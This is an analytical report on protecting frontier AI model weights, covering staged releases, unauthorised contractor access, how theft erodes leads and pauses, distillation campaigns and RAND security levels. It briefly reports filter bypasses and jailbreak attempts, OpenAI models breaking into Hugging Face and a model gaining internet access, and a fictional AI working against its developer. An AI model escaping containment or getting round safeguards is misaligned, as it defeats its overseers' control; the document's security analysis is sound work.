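Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview explains that the restriction was voluntary, since the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the policy has no threshold for hacking ability. A large improvement in hacking therefore does not by itself trigger a recommendation for stronger weight security, even though it makes the weights more attractive to criminals and intelligence services.

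According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that Mozilla had used Mythos to fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. These results support the case for a head start, but the figure of more than 10,000 counts flaws that partners found, which remain a risk until the software's owners fix them.

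The weights needed protection before the programme began. By the time of the announcement, Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks, since 24 February, and some partners had been using the model for several weeks. Someone who stole the weights in March would have had the model before most of the defenders Anthropic wanted to help.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights

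On 9 June, nine weeks after the preview, Anthropic released two products based on a new model. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 was initially available only to Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two products, Fable has "the same underlying model weights as Mythos 5" but comes with additional safeguards.

The most important of these safeguards are filters that cover more than Anthropic's earlier ones. If a Fable user asks about hacking, biology or chemistry, or appears to be trying to copy the model from its answers, the filters pass the request to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the other sessions, Fable performed about as well as Mythos.

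The filters made a large difference in tests. Mythos 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had evaluated on hacking tasks. But Fable made no progress on a set of these tasks when the filters blocked requests instead of passing them to Opus. Those tests did not include attempts to get around the filters. Outside researchers tried to do so for more than 1,000 hours in a paid challenge and found no universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

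The filters are separate programs from the model, so someone who copied the weights from a server running Fable would have the model that Anthropic sells as Mythos 5. A thief therefore has no reason to target the servers that Glasswing partners use if the servers for ordinary customers are easier to attack.

Releasing Fable also put the restricted model's weights on more machines. Anthropic can keep the number of Mythos users small, but every server that runs Fable, including those at the three cloud companies, needs a copy of the same weights. If Anthropic had trained a separate public model without the dangerous abilities, a thief who broke into the public service would have gained much less. But Anthropic would have had to train and test another model, and ordinary users might have lost useful abilities along with the dangerous ones.

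Anthropic also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give well-resourced attackers significant help with biology, and some of those attackers presumably work for governments. That weakens the reason it gave in 2025 for leaving state hackers out of its security standard. Anthropic has nevertheless continued the arrangement. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which describes the November 2026 version, confirms that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are also the same underlying model.

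### The contractors who reached Mythos Preview

Anthropic lost control over who used Mythos Preview soon after announcing it. According to The Next Web's summary of the company's August Risk Report, a few contractors from outside data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a secret code that lets software send requests to a model. The key gave them access to several models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the filters for biological weapons.

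Anthropic learned of the problem in April from an outside tip. It contained the incident within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not take any model weights, see customer data or break into the company's main networks.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a small group from a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day it was announced. Fortune reported that one member was a contractor and that the group was not using the model for attacks. This is probably the same incident, since the dates and the contractor's role fit, but none of these accounts confirms this.

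Vetting the Glasswing partners could not have prevented the incident Anthropic described, because the contractors got in through a system for collecting training data. An expert quoted by Fortune thought the breadth of access had made unauthorised use likely. The staged release failed almost immediately to control who used the model, but it preserved most of the defenders' head start, because only a few unauthorised users had access and they lost it after two weeks.

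Anthropic responded less than two hours after the tip but had not noticed the access on its own, so the contractors could have continued for months if nobody had reported them. It also could not take back the answers they had already received. After reviewing the logs, Anthropic considered the risk low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) agreed that biological misuse was unlikely and worried most that someone had used the answers to train another model.

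### Losing access compared with losing the weights

Staged access failed in both the contractor incident and the LLaMA leak, but only Anthropic could undo most of the loss. The table compares what the contractors had with what a thief would have gained by copying the Mythos weights.

| | Unauthorised access to the hosted model | A stolen copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the use | Anthropic cancels the key or closes the route | Anthropic cannot end it |
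| Learning what the person did | Anthropic can check its logs | The only logs are the thief's own |
| Amount of use | Limited by the account and Anthropic's servers | Limited by the thief's chips |
| Changing the model | Not possible through an ordinary key | The thief can retrain it and remove refusals |
| Sharing it | Others can use the key until it stops working | Others can keep working copies indefinitely |
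| What remains after discovery | Answers, including any flaws the model found | The answers and the model itself |

Anthropic's control over the hosted versions was clearest in June. On 12 June, the US government ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its filters. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. It then trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave its approval on 26 June.

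Neither the order nor the new filter would have affected a stolen copy. The suspension would have helped a thief, because defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for about two weeks while the thief could have kept using it.

Anthropic also has some evidence that its controls work on the models it hosts. In a report on misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the attackers in its cases had used weaker Claude models and that it had found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. It keeps records of requests to these models for 30 days, which helps it detect attacks spread over many requests. But this evidence doesn't cover a stolen copy running on someone else's machines.

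### A theft in week 2 of a 12-week head start

The benefit of a head start depends on when the first attacker gets the model. Suppose a model can find 1,200 serious flaws, defenders fix 100 a week, and no attacker has a comparable model for 12 weeks. Defenders then fix the last flaw just as attackers get a comparable model. Real programmes are much less tidy, but the example can be used to calculate the effect of a theft.

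One way to measure the danger is in flaw-weeks. A flaw-week is one week in which an attacker with the model can exploit one unfixed flaw. If the number of unfixed flaws falls steadily from 1,200 to zero over 12 weeks, an attacker who has the model from the first day gets ½ × 12 × 1,200 = 7,200 flaw-weeks. An attacker who steals the weights at the end of week 2, when 1,000 flaws remain, and can use them immediately gets ½ × 10 × 1,000 = 5,000.

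| When the attacker can use the model | Flaws still open | Flaw-weeks of danger | Share of the head start's benefit that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first day | 1,200 | 7,200 | 0% |
| After week 2 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 31% |
| After week 4 | 800 | 3,200 | 56% |
| After week 12 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The theft destroys more than two-thirds of the benefit against this attacker. The row for week 4 could describe a thief who takes the files in week 2 but needs two more weeks to get the model running. Defences that only slow a thief down are therefore worth having, especially early on, when each week of delay prevents the most flaw-weeks. In practice, defenders probably get less done in the first weeks, because they have to learn to use the model and confirm its findings, so an early thief might have even more open flaws to exploit than in the example.

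The table describes the danger from one attacker. Defenders still have their full 12 weeks against everyone else if the thief keeps the copy secret, but not if the thief publishes it, as happened with LLaMA.

A theft matters less once other developers offer similar models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says, as opinion and without test results, that GLM 5.3, a freely available model, was already as capable as Mythos 5. If that was right, stealing Mythos in August would have given attackers little they couldn't get for free, and the head start was largely over.

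If someone steals the model during the head start, however, the restriction can harm the people it is meant to protect. In April, only about 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview. Had it been stolen that month, a hospital or software company outside the programme would have been unable to check its own systems with the model, while facing an attacker who had it. A developer that discovers the theft can quickly give more defenders access and press software owners to fix the most dangerous flaws first. A developer that doesn't notice the theft will probably keep to its original schedule, withholding the model from defenders to keep it from attackers even though one attacker already has it.

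## Pauses and slowdowns when a rival may hold the model

A pause uses up part of a developer's lead, the time a rival would need to match its best model. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies signed a petition for a coordinated slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) noted that a company slowing down alone may fall behind. A company that is far enough ahead can slow down and stay ahead, provided that its rivals have to build their own models rather than steal one.

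### What a theft does to a lead

Suppose a developer is nine months ahead of its closest rival and stops all development for three months. If the rival keeps working, the developer resumes with a six-month lead. Now suppose the rival steals the model just before the pause and needs one month to run it and start building on it. The rival then has two months to improve the model before the pause ends, so the developer resumes two months behind.

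If L is the lead, P the pause and S the thief's start-up time, all in months, and both sides progress at the same pace whenever they are working, then:

Lead after a pause without theft = L − P = 9 − 3 = 6

Lead after a pause with theft = S − P = 1 − 3 = −2

The pause shortens the developer's lead by three months in both cases. The theft shortens it by another L − S, or eight months, whether or not the developer pauses. The longest the developer can pause without falling behind therefore drops from nine months to one. A developer that has not noticed the theft will still think it can pause for nine months.

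In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), China steals the leading American company's best model in February 2027. That autumn, the company finds evidence that a newer model is working against it and has to decide whether to slow down, with its Chinese rival only about two months behind. In one ending, the company carries on because it fears falling behind, and it eventually loses control of its AI. In the other, it slows down, and the US government helps it stay ahead by giving it other American companies' computing power.

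### Unequal computing power and research speed

The second ending drops the calculation's assumption that both sides have equal resources. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading US company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. He thinks this advantage might make the US company's research 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable models, as they would after a theft.

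At that ratio, the thief does about as much work in two months as the developer does in one. When the developer resumes, it is behind by about a month of work at its own pace, and it catches up in a little over two months. The result is worse for the developer if a government gives one company the computing power of several, as China could.

Start-up time matters just as much. A thief that needs four months to find chips and rebuild the software around the model would still be one month behind after a three-month pause. Restrictions on chip exports can delay the thief's start and slow its later work, so they remain useful after a theft. This supports Parrack's view that the main US advantage is computing power, since a thief cannot copy a data centre. He calls the lead in research "functionally illusory" if China can erase it by stealing weights, copying research secrets or distilling American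 models.

The calculation also assumes that research continues at its present speed. If the stolen model makes AI progress ten times as fast, two months of work with it produce as much progress as 20 months without it. The gain would be smaller if the model multiplied only research labour, since the thief would still need chips for experiments.

### Anthropic's promise to delay

In Appendix A of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic makes two promises to delay, both about models that cross its threshold for automated research. One applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic will then delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

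The other promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that strong argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but does not promise to pause.

The appendix doesn't mention theft, but theft affects the first promise indirectly because the strong argument has to be "along the lines of" Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations. For these models, the recommendations cover theft by teams that leading states support. So if Anthropic is clearly ahead, the recommended security, roughly RAND's SL4, becomes close to a condition for continuing.

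A theft could also make the promise backfire. If Anthropic did not notice the theft, it would still believe it was ahead and would keep delaying while the thief improved the stolen model. If Anthropic did notice, it could decide that its lead was gone and end the delay. It is less clear whether a government that only copied the model would count as a competitor that had developed one. Resuming work might help Anthropic stay ahead of the thief, but unless Anthropic had first fixed the security weakness, the thief could steal the improved model too.

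### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had paused some training for two weeks in the summer. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, were still on hold in August.

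These pauses did not depend on an assumption that rivals would stop too. OpenAI attributed the summer slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability. The September pause also followed a containment failure, and a suspected theft did not trigger either one.

An eleven-day pause is too short for theft to add much to the competitive disadvantage of pausing. A rival that stole the model on the first day and needed a month to start running it would not have been ready when OpenAI resumed. Future pauses could last longer. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with the most advanced models. A pause under that rule would last as long as the documentation took, which could be longer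 than a thief would need to start running a stolen model.

### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different kind of slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time for safety research. He wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate first, and their governments then to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He said that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the US lead.

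In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement.

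A foreign rival that stole the model would not have to wait before using it for AI research. If the rival stole it on the day training ended and needed 30 days to start, it could begin that research 30 to 60 days before the company that built the model. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and on the same assumptions Anthropic would start 16 days before the rival. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Each extension would give more time for safety work but would also increase the advantage of a rival that ignored the wait.

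In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much these measures would delay fully automated AI research. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, stressed that the estimates were very uncertain. The table subtracts his median delays from the hypothetical nine-month lead and from the one-month lead that remains after a theft. The row for OpenAI assumes that its pause delayed it by the full 11 days.

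| Measure | Estimated delay | Lead left without theft | Lead left after theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to training its next model | 2–3 days | 8.9 months | 0.9 months |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 8.6 months | 0.6 months |
| A 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks | 8.5 months | 0.5 months |
| A 60–90 day wait for every new model | 2 months | 7 months | 1 month behind |
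| A complete three-month halt | 3 months | 6 months | 2 months behind |

Companies' voluntary measures are so small that they would preserve a lead even after a theft but add little time for safety work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses the 14-day wait as inadequate. Even with the six more generations of Claude he assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would total only 84 days.

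Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His answer to the risk that China catches up relies heavily on chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises that answer as saying that the US has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Anthropic wrote in *2028 AI leadership* that the US might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped both evasion of export controls and distillation. Theft of weights would also have to be rare, because a rival that needed one month to get stolen weights running could cut even a 24-month lead to one month.

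*Policy on the AI Exponential*, another of Anthropic's legislative proposals, describes model weights as valuable targets for attackers, including "well-resourced state actors", and proposes security duties covering threats from inside and outside a company. Those duties matter more if the same law also makes developers wait. Amodei's November outline would require companies to assess security risks, among others, when they start training a new model or using it internally, so lawmakers could base the length of the wait on that assessment.

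### Limits on how capable models become

On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI may surpass people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that AI companies would agree on the limits and that a developer would need adequate safeguards before each step up. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, adds that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety, security and alignment grew. OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind faster ones.

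A shared limit reduces what a participating company can gain from theft. If every participant has to stop at the same level, stealing a model only gets those behind there sooner. The limit also caps how capable a stolen model can be. But a thief outside the agreement would start at the limit and could go beyond it while the participants waited.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman acknowledged that countries "have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems". That stake gives governments a reason to stay outside an agreement to pause or slow development, and to steal model weights from its members.

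The first safeguard test would be whether developers can reliably monitor what a model is doing. A developer could pass this test and still be unable to monitor a stolen copy. Later tests could cover security, but the proposal has few details, and Faisal points out that it contains no numerical limit, timetable or means of enforcement. The main measure, a score for how well a model predicts text, would also depend on developers reporting their own results, and a government secretly running a stolen model would not report any.

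### More time for defenders and thieves

Parrack counts better security among the benefits of slowing down, though he thinks AI companies would probably need help to withstand state attackers. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so if a steadier pace prevented such setbacks, the company might lose little time overall.

A pause also helps thieves, because it gives them more time to steal the leading model before a better one replaces it. Normally, a theft that takes a year to prepare may yield only an outdated model.

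Which effect is larger depends on how much the developer improves its security. Suppose thieves have a 2% chance of success each month, and the developer has 12 months of work left on a planned series of models. The chance of at least one theft before it finishes is:

Without a pause: 1 − 0.98^12 = 21.5%

With a three-month pause and no better security: 1 − 0.98^15 = 26.1%

With a three-month pause that halves the monthly risk afterwards: 1 − 0.98^3 × 0.99^12 = 16.6%

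In this example, the pause reduces the chance of theft if it cuts the later monthly risk by more than about a quarter, from 2% to below about 1.5%. An 11-day pause would need a cut of only about 3%. A short pause to fix a known weakness is therefore easy to justify, while a long one requires major security improvements.

Even very strong protection may not be enough for a slowdown of several years. Under one demanding definition, security is "state-proof" if a top-priority operation by a leading state has only a 10 to 20% chance of stealing the weights within two years. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of theft over six years would be 27 to 49%.

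Lifland thinks making the risks of AI very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. He therefore wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry criticised Amodei's first essay, which also asked the US not to sell advanced chips to China. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the US must be prepared to threaten restrictions to get a mutual deal.

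A secret theft would distort those negotiations, because the US would overestimate how much it had to offer by slowing down and how long it could safely wait for an answer. If the talks fail, Lifland thinks the US should resume development as slowly as it can without losing to China. To choose that speed, the US would need to know how large its lead is, and after an unnoticed theft it might plan around a lead of nine months when it had only one month.

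## Copying a model's abilities through its outputs

A rival can shorten a developer's lead without stealing any weights. It can train its own model on the leading model's outputs, or learn the developer's techniques from employees and internal documents. Securing the weights prevents neither. Many safety commitments that depend on weight security therefore also need protection against these other methods.

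### What distillation produces

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* notes that developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that the amount of high-quality training data strongly affects how advanced a model becomes, so researchers favour methods that generate such data automatically.

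Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces the term to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. In the original method, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. At each position in a text, training reduces this error:

Error = −Σ P(token, teacher) × log P(token, student)

The sum covers every token the model could produce, but a customer of a commercial model usually sees only the token the teacher chose. The error then becomes −log P(chosen token, student). The student gets less information from each answer, so it needs a large number of examples.

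A model trained on another model's outputs is usually weaker than the original. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that foreign companies could not replicate the full capabilities of American models this way but could sell similar models more cheaply, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

Distillation costs much less than developing the same abilities independently, but it takes more work than running a stolen model. The copier needs a capable model to train, chips to train it on and many answers from the original model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, partly to techniques that include distillation. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model, but they cite analysts who put its total hardware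 spending at well over $500 million.

A stolen model refuses dangerous requests until the thief retrains it, whereas a student model's safeguards depend mainly on its own developer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that a student can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. Distillation can therefore still produce a model that can help with weapons when filters block answers about them.

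Distillation works only on models the copier can query. Anthropic had seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public could not use. Staged access can therefore protect a model from distillation, but a thief can take the weights before any release.

### The campaigns against American models

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory on distillation. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, lists versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok among the targets. The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but CyberScoop reported that they described these campaigns as the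 core of the companies' AI strategy.

The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", as quoted in Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation*. This is a weaker charge than saying the government directed them. None of the six companies appears to have responded publicly to the advisory. The Chinese embassy in Washington had called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

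Two days after the advisory, Anthropic published its own findings on seven Chinese companies. The largest figure, 151 million exchanges, is for Alibaba alone. The daily averages below assume that Alibaba and Moonshot were active throughout the three months.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
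| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic gave no totals for the other two, SenseTime and MiniMax. For comparison, Toner cites Anthropic's February disclosure of over 16 million exchanges by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax combined.

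These numbers measure traffic rather than what the student models learned. Zhipu used many of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models' work. The attributions rest on an investigation by Anthropic, which competes with these companies. The agencies named five of the same seven companies, which supports Anthropic's account, although they may have relied partly on evidence from American developers.

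SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors that had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic can keep its weights on guarded servers, but it has to send answers to customers and has little control over what happens to those answers afterwards. Legal protection is also limited, and LawAI, a legal research organisation, considers distillation very unlikely to support a successful trade secret claim under current US law.

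### What Anthropic's defences achieve

Anthropic defines a distillation attack as the "unauthorized, systematic extraction of a model's output transcripts" to train another model, in a passage quoted by thezvi. The attacker must also have got around controls such as regional restrictions. According to the security blog's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an attack counts as successful if it meets two conditions:

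- The attacker collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more.
- Training on them produces a real improvement on tests of high-risk agent abilities, namely coding, hacking and biology.

The first condition is very hard to prevent at the scale of Alibaba's campaign. If transcripts averaged 50 exchanges each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would make about three million transcripts, and Anthropic would have had to block more than 99.6% of them to keep the total below 10,000. Banning accounts is unlikely to achieve this, because when Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

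Anthropic tries to make each transcript less useful for training other models. Claude gives customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and on Fable 5 a smaller model shortens some of the text written between the steps of a task. To measure the effect, Anthropic trained models on transcripts from its own service. The defences clearly reduced those models' gains in agentic coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them.

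Such tests depend heavily on what they assume about the attacker. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, a paper on defences that alter a model's output, argues that researchers lack a shared description of the attacker and so struggle to compare these methods. A company with a better student model, or with time to adapt, might gain more than Anthropic's test models did. The defences also leave honest customers with less of the reasoning that could help them check the model's work.

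Zhipu's behaviour offers some evidence from outside the laboratory. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards. This is what one would expect from Google's argument about collective action.

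The episode also suggests how a restricted release could fail without anyone stealing the weights. Zhipu also develops its own methods, so it is unclear how much distillation contributed to GLM 5.3, the freely available model that the security blog ranks with Mythos 5. But if it contributed a lot, Anthropic could have kept the Mythos weights perfectly secure and still seen similar abilities become public through a competitor's model.

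### Why know-how is harder to guard than a file

RAND's July 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues is about algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or more efficient. These insights include ways to train a model, improve it after training and run it more cheaply. The report draws on a workshop and follow-up work with 20 experts.

RAND identified 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to insights. These six include drawing secrets out of employees in conversation, learning them from former staff and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts worried most about human sources. They thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and careless former employees.

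Limits on network speed help protect large weight files but are almost useless for protecting techniques. A limit of 10 megabytes per second would delay the theft of a large model by days, but a three-kilobyte description of a technique could be copied in less than a thousandth of a second. An employee can also memorise it. RAND found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. The basic idea behind the transformer, the design used in most language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Many researchers and engineers also need to know a technique to use it, while most of them can use a model without handling its weights.

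RAND's five insight security levels are designed to counter the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights. The main principle is compartmentalisation, dividing information so that few people know a complete technique. The first two levels mostly require ordinary good practice. Level 3 adds formal classification of information and programmes to detect insider threats. Levels 4 and 5 could require isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. These restrictions interfere with daily work more than guarding weights does, because researchers make progress partly by talking to each other.

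Stolen insights can help a rival build several generations of models if it has the chips, data and staff to use them. RAND cites research finding that the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Techniques that represent m months of such progress therefore reduce the required computing power by a factor of 2^(m/8). At that rate, a Chinese company with no equivalent techniques of its own could offset the 3.5-fold computing advantage that Parrack estimated for its leading American counterpart by stealing techniques worth a little over 14 months of progress.

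| | Stolen weights | Distillation | Stolen insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rival gets | The model itself | A different, usually weaker model | Methods for building its own models |
| What it still needs | Chips to run the model | A model to train, chips and many answers | Chips, data and skilled staff |
| Safeguards in the result | Trained refusals, until the thief removes them | Mainly those the rival adds | Those the rival adds |
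| Models at risk | Released and unreleased | Those the rival can question | Current and future |

### How closing other routes encourages theft

As Anthropic warned in August, measures against distillation make weight theft comparatively more attractive. A rival choosing between the two methods might compare:

Gain from distillation = value of the student − cost of making it

Gain from theft = P(success) × value of the stolen model − cost of the operation

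Suppose a student is worth $100 million to the rival and costs $20 million to make, for a gain of $80 million. A stolen model is worth $300 million, but the attempt to steal it costs $50 million and has a 40% chance of success, for an expected gain of $70 million, so the rival prefers distillation. If new defences halve the student's value, the gain from distillation falls to $30 million and theft becomes the better choice, although stealing the model is no easier than before. To make distillation the better choice again, the developer would have to reduce the chance of a successful theft to below about 27%. Below about 17%, theft would not be worth attempting.

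A state can use both distillation and theft, but defences against distillation still increase its incentive to steal the weights. In this example, a successful theft adds $200 million to the value the state already gets from distillation without the defences, and $250 million with them.

Many companies that use distillation would be unable or unwilling to break into an American developer. Zhipu, for instance, responded to Fable's defences by querying other models. But a government aware of the campaigns could decide to steal weights on its companies' behalf when distillation stops working. Anthropic's current security standard does not cover this type of attacker, so better defences against distillation could lead to more attempted thefts by the attackers Anthropic is least prepared to stop.

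The predicted shift towards theft is a good reason to strengthen weight security before or alongside the other defences, but it does little to justify tolerating distillation, which companies already practise on a huge scale. The other defences also stop working if the weights are stolen, because a thief can make the model produce as many transcripts as the available chips allow, with its full reasoning and the probability of every token, and train student models on them without creating false accounts. The weights can also reveal some of the developer's techniques, which is why RAND's insight levels build on suitable protection for the weights.

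Weight security therefore makes sense as the first assumption in a safety plan, but a plan may need others. A developer that counts on a nine-month lead must also assume that rivals cannot catch up through distillation or leaked techniques. A developer that restricts a model because of its hacking abilities must assume that nobody will distil similar abilities from a less protected model and publish the result.

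## How far developers are from stopping state attackers

OpenAI and Anthropic protect their model weights at or just below level 3 of RAND's five-level scale, according to security reviews that the *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026. RAND designed level 3 to stop criminals, industrial spies and insiders, and levels 4 and 5 to stop states. If the ratings are right, neither company can count on stopping even the standard operations of a leading state's hackers.

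### The December 2026 reviews

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, cites two unnamed people familiar with the matter as the source for the ratings. Anthropic disputed the Financial Times' description of the assessments and said RAND made them without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the report. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) adds that the ratings apply to each company rather than to its models, so a company might protect its newest model better than its rating suggests.

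A reviewer without internal access can read published documents, interview people and examine internet-facing systems, but cannot check whether a second employee has to approve every request for the weights or whether the monitoring would catch someone copying them. Anthropic's objection therefore casts doubt on any judgment about whether security reaches SL3 or falls just below it, though RAND could have missed weaknesses as easily as controls. The objection does little to weaken the larger finding, because Anthropic conceded in its August risk report that no leading developer could yet stop state attackers.

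A rating just below SL3 is also consistent with Anthropic's published policy. The policy doesn't cover many of the insiders that RAND's SL3 covers, so Anthropic could meet its own standard without reaching SL3.

Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has examined how OpenAI and Anthropic protect themselves, told the *Financial Times* that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that she thought the companies needed to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and let fewer employees reach sensitive information. These measures could slow model development. Rosen also wanted the US government to give the companies classified threat assessments and specialist help.

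Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between what the companies say about the risks of AI and what they spend on security. She said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

Other outside assessments are similar. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, and *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most of them between SL2 and SL3. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, had met insiders from several leading companies and found that some of the companies had very poor defences against espionage. These assessments may share a weakness with RAND's, since outsiders have to rely largely on interviews and public documents.

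The reviews became public two days after the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects banking, communications and government secrets. According to Mehta, US officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed software that could break certain encryption standards. A spy inside either company could look for that software as well as the weights. If the companies' models did much of the work of developing the software, a government that stole one of those models might also be able to repeat that work.

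### Intrusions at AI companies

The *International AI Safety Report* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, apart from leaks such as LLaMA's. The December 2026 coverage warns of what a theft could do but reports none. But intruders have got into other parts of AI companies several times.

In 2023, a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Other security incidents at AI developers include a former Google engineer's theft of trade secrets, contractors' unauthorised use of Mythos Preview and a break-in by OpenAI's own models.

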